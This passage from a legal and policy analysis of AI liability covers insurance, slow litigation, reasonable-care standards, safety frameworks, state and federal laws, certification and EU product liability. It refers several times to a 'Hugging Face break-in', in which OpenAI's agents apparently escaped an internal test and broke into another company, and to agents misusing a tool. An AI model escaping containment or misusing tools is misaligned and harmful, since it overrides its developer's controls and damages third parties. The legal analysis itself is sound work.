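The amount of insurance available is a harder limit. Trout estimates in an earlier paper that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage. For the $50 billion developer in the example, a policy that large would raise the money available to victims to $70 billion. If the insurer priced the risk perfectly, the precaution would save the developer $35 million under strict liability instead of $25 million, but it would still cost $100 million. An insurer could achieve more by refusing to cover the release unless the developer took the precaution.

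The developer might then go without insurance. Trout therefore wants the law to require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. Because each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, each would have a reason to monitor the others. The nuclear industry has such a mutual.

Insurers, however, have been retreating from AI risk. In 2025, insurance brokers generally expected ordinary policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from false answers and copyright claims. The policies seldom mentioned AI, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favor. As losses grew, more insurers wrote exclusions for AI. Trout cites a November 2025 report that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI. By 2026, the think tank CSIS was describing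 this retreat as a threat to innovation.

The largest risks had little insurance even before these changes. Policies usually exclude failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap the payment for any single claim. According to Trout, by January 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough coverage for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced.

An uninsured developer has a stronger reason to avoid accidents because it bears the loss itself. But it is more likely to run out of money before compensating everyone, and no insurer checks its precautions. Trout expects the biggest companies to set up their own insurers, which would provide no independent check, and smaller ones to go uninsured. He also fears that insurers could suddenly withdraw, as they did after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They lost $32.5 billion and then limited their terrorism coverage or stopped selling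 it, and major building projects stalled until the government stepped in.

Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that developers should have to report more about their risks and safeguards. Insurers could then price the risk better and would gain less from helping customers hide it. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that twenty years ago the government could have required similar reports on cyberattacks but left the job to insurers.

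## What could define reasonable care for AI faster than verdicts?

Companies that hold personal data got a usable security standard from regulators and technical bodies while courts still disagreed about harm. AI developers already have several documents that could serve the same purpose, including some they wrote themselves, and these matter more if courts are slow.

### How long the AI cases take

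| Case | Harm | Complaint | First ruling on the claims | Time from harm to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | May 2023 | June 2023 | January 2024 | 8 months |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | October 2024 | May 2025 | 15 months |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | August 2025 | None by early December 2026 | More than 19 months |
| California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | November 2026 | None by early December 2026 | More than 4 months |

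The first rulings in *Walters* and *Garcia* only let the suits continue. In *Walters*, the Georgia judge addressed reasonable care without a trial, 24 months after ChatGPT made its false claim about Walters.

Developers release new models much faster than civil cases reach trial. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 five months later. At that pace, a developer would release six newer versions during the 33.1 months that a typical federal civil case takes to reach trial.

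A jury may therefore judge practices that the developer has already abandoned. Character Technologies stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for private certification of AI, argues that the field will have changed so much by trial that companies are unlikely to learn anything about reasonable care from the outcome. A juror might have to decide whether a company chose the right safety tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy.

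Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, adds that chance would determine who writes the standard and what it covers, because courts pick jurors at random and the practices they examine depend on the facts of whichever case arrives first. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom.

The objection applies mainly to detailed technical rules. A ruling that a developer should have used a particular filter in 2026 may be useless by 2029. But the duties to test a model before release, monitor it, and respond to warnings change much more slowly. The bank in *Patco* lost because nobody reviewed the payments its software flagged as suspicious, and that lesson still applies although banks have replaced the software. A jury could decide in 2029 whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests on July 7, 2026, two days after it shut down a tool that its agents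 were misusing.

General duties don't specify how much testing is enough. A jury can easily find a developer negligent if it ran no tests. But if a developer tested for two weeks and missed a dangerous ability that nobody had seen before, jurors would need experts to explain what a careful developer would have known at the time.

### The reasonable AI modeler

A jury also has to decide whom to compare the developer with. Choi describes a reasonable AI modeler, who knows what a prudent person in that job would know. An unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would face the same standard, and neither could plead ignorance of a common technique. But the standard would vary with the job. A court might expect a model designer to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and compare a person who cleans training data with a high school or college graduate.

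Choi sees some reason to hope that developers will agree on good practice, because there are few of them and they all train neural networks of similar design on large amounts of data. If they do not agree, he suggests that courts could treat them like doctors. A doctor who follows a recognized minority school of medicine is not negligent just because most doctors disagree, and a developer could defend an unusual safety method on the same grounds. Experts would have to testify about what developers do, which would make those practices more public. Courts could still condemn practices that nobody defends, and Choi recommends compiling a list of them.

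### Voluntary frameworks

The most specific documents come from the developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a safety framework in 2023 or 2024. These frameworks list dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe the safeguards the company will add if its tests find them in a model.

A plaintiff could use a developer's framework to show that the developer knew about a danger and considered a safeguard practical. The developer would then have trouble arguing that the safeguard cost too much. If several developers promise the same safeguard, their promises are also evidence of custom. Courts usually treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. If they were the standard, a company with demanding rules would face more liability than a competitor that promised nothing.

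NIST, the federal standards agency behind the Cybersecurity Framework, published an AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The voluntary framework asks companies to govern, map, measure and manage their risks. Choi considers it too vague to settle much, because NIST leaves the choice of measurements and acceptable risk levels to "human judgment". NIST also acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure AI risk.

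A 2025 Texas statute gives companies that substantially comply with the framework a defense when the state's attorney general enforces the statute against them. The defense does not apply to negligence suits, so it is much narrower than the one Ohio gives companies that have data breaches.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that the NIST framework matters in court even without such a statute, because courts look at industry standards when they assess care. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI suggests that companies plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. A review of AI companies that year found that many did not appear to have such a plan. Kierans and colleagues conclude that these companies are probably already breaching a duty of care, even if few of their competitors have a plan either, because Hand held in *The T. J. Hooper*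 that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

This conclusion goes too far. The plan is one of about 200 suggestions in the supplement, and NIST lets companies choose among them. Kierans and colleagues concede that some developers may have plans they have not published. A developer without a plan is liable only if a plan would have prevented someone's injury. OpenAI did halt its tests in July 2026, and the dispute is about why it restarted them so soon. Still, a plaintiff could use the NIST documents to show that the precaution was well known, which is stronger evidence than the customer in *Silverpop* could offer.

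The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more demanding. Developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Signatories agree to write a safety framework, assess a model's risks before release, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

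The code does not bind American courts, and a foreign code is a poor basis for negligence per se. It could still help a plaintiff apply the Hand formula, because a developer that already takes a precaution for European customers cannot easily argue that it is too expensive in the United States. The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office access to developers' internal records, but Kierans and colleagues point out that it gives injured people none. A plaintiff in an American court could request the same records in discovery.

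### Outside evaluators

In 2026 two of the leading developers began giving outside evaluators much closer access to their work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, six people from METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their staff publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

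Two companies are too few to establish a custom, but a plaintiff would not need to show that most developers have outside evaluators. When Hand found the tug owner liable in *The T. J. Hooper*, only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios. The agreements are evidence that the precaution was available and affordable by late 2026. They would be weaker evidence in a case about events in July, because a court judges care by what was known and available at the time.

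The agreements also do not specify what a developer must do when an evaluator finds a problem. Even so, a developer that released a model despite an evaluator's written warning would be in much the same position as Patco's bank.

### What the states require

A legislature can set a duty before anyone has been hurt. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Judges would still have had to decide what was reasonable, but the bill gave them factors to consider, including the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people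 used them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, but it contains no general duty of reasonable care. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The table compares them using Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) and, for Illinois's effective dates, Wilson Sonsini (2026).

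| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Yearly outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Mostly January 2027 | 72 hours | $3 million for a repeat violation | Yes |

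New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments then brought the law close to SB 53.

These penalties are small for the companies concerned. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the invented example of the Hugging Face break-in, two more weeks of checks cost $2 million, so even a developer certain to pay the penalty would save money by skipping them. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million.

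The laws could have more effect in private suits. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that did not follow its published framework broke the law and is presumptively negligent. But this presumption, called negligence per se, covers only the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, and the legislature wrote SB 53 to prevent catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The family of one teenager would probably not qualify for the presumption, but could still offer the framework as evidence of what a careful developer does.

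SB 53 also lets each company write its own rules on the broad topics the law requires it to cover. A developer that promised little and kept its promises would comply. Judges enforcing the law would mostly compare what a company did with what it had published, as the FTC did in its first security cases. They would seldom have to decide whether the published rules were good enough.

Illinois's audits could give juries more evidence. Auditors must report any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a California legislative analysis that compares the two states. The developer must publish a summary. After a data breach, companies often had their lawyers direct the investigation to keep the findings out of court. That would be much harder to do with a legally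 required annual audit, because the developer would have commissioned it whether or not it expected a lawsuit.

An earlier version of SB 53 also included yearly audits, but California's legislature removed them. In opposing another bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups argued that AI auditing is "virtually non-existent" as a profession and lacks common procedures and enough resources. The groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but Illinois's auditors will have to work without a settled method.

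### The American Law Institute

Judges may prefer guidance from other lawyers. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, began a project on civil liability for AI in 2024. Its publications have no legal force until a court adopts them, but they can be very influential. Ball describes how the Institute's 1964 rule on strict liability for defective products became law in most states within a few years.

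The AI project may have less influence. It will produce principles, which the Institute writes when there is too little settled law to summarize, so judges cannot treat them as a statement of existing law. The Institute's projects also usually take several years. The principles could help courts decide who bears the loss when a developer, a business and a user all contributed to it, but a legal body is unlikely to specify how a developer should test a model for hacking ability.

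### Certification as a defense

Some proposals would let experts approve a developer's precautions in advance and give the approval weight in court. Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, and each would write its own safety standards and audit the developers that chose to join. A certified developer would be immune from tort suits over harm from other people's misuse of its models. It would lose the protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

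Ball compares AI with the telephone network and the electricity grid. Someone defrauded by a caller cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy. He also doubts that foreseeability can limit an AI developer's liability, because people can use general intelligence for almost anything, so a developer could foresee almost any misuse.

He also considers lawsuits an inefficient way to compensate people. He cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid out in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal program for vaccine injuries. That comparison does not support his plan, which as outlined includes no compensation program. If a criminal used a certified model to steal someone's savings, the victim could sue only the criminal, whom the police might never find.

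Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding people, so his plan would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

Certifiers would also depend on the developers that pay them, and might compete for business by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax certifier's license, which would remove the protection from every developer it had approved. Each developer would then have a reason to avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission might hesitate to revoke the license of a certifier that covered most of the industry. Certifiers would also need staff who understand frontier models, and many such people have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Ball suggests requiring staff to sell those shares and limiting how many former industry employees a certifier can have.

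California considered a weaker form of this protection and then removed most of it. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private certifiers. According to Plural Policy's *SB 813*, a court hearing a suit over personal injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The bill stalled in committee that May.

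Newsom signed a very different version on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to undergo audits, and an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. A judge would probably have admitted a competent audit as evidence anyway. Certifiers may charge developers market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. Under the law, failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself make a company liable.

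The new law is not much faster than a lawsuit. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for certifiers, more than 34 months after the bill was introduced in February 2025. That is about a month longer than the median wait for a federal civil trial. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in CIO Dive, expects these laws to be a first step toward a system in which more audits are required or expected.

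Other states are also cautious. Connecticut's legislature has approved a voluntary pilot program, and Virginia has ordered a study. Ohio legislators have introduced a bill, *H. B. No. 628*, to license certifiers.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question nationally, and its members have proposed both creating and limiting liability. Two Senate bills from 2025 show the range. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue AI developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from suits over mistakes that professionals such as doctors make with the developers' AI tools, if the developers published specified information about their models. Neither bill has become law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year pause on state AI laws.

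The main proposal in 2026 would regulate developers without deciding when they are liable to victims. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on the development of AI models for three years but expressly preserve common law remedies, including negligence suits, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Licensed auditors would check whether a developer had complied with the law and whether its framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. SB 53 does not require anyone to make that second assessment, and a court could use it as evidence of reasonable care.

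The draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This immunity might attract firms to a new and risky business, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had argued in California that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence.

Commentators disagree about whether the draft's penalties are stricter than the states'. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the maximum of $1 million per violation per day a vast increase. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft may be more lenient in some cases, because the state laws do not clearly limit the total for a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The draft would be harsher on a single violation that lasted a month, for which a developer could owe about $30 million.

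In July the sponsors turned the draft's rules for developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to BillTrack50, it would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, one of the sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, sought to add requirements for containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Such requirements would address the precaution that a jury would have most trouble judging in a suit by Hugging Face. But Congress moves slowly too. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September.

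### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union has avoided defining reasonable care by making producers strictly liable for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, treats software and AI systems as products. Courts ask whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires, and they may consider how it learns after its release.

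The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. It presumes a defect if the developer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the plaintiff may only have to show that a defect was likely. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal to let American juries infer carelessness from a model's behavior.

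A developer can still usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defense. It cannot escape liability because the defect appeared only after release if it still controlled the product through updates, as most frontier developers do.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. A family like the Raines could bring a claim. Hugging Face could not, because only individuals can claim and OpenAI's agents were part of an internal test, not a product on the market. Most data-breach victims would also get little from the directive, because it does not compensate purely financial losses.
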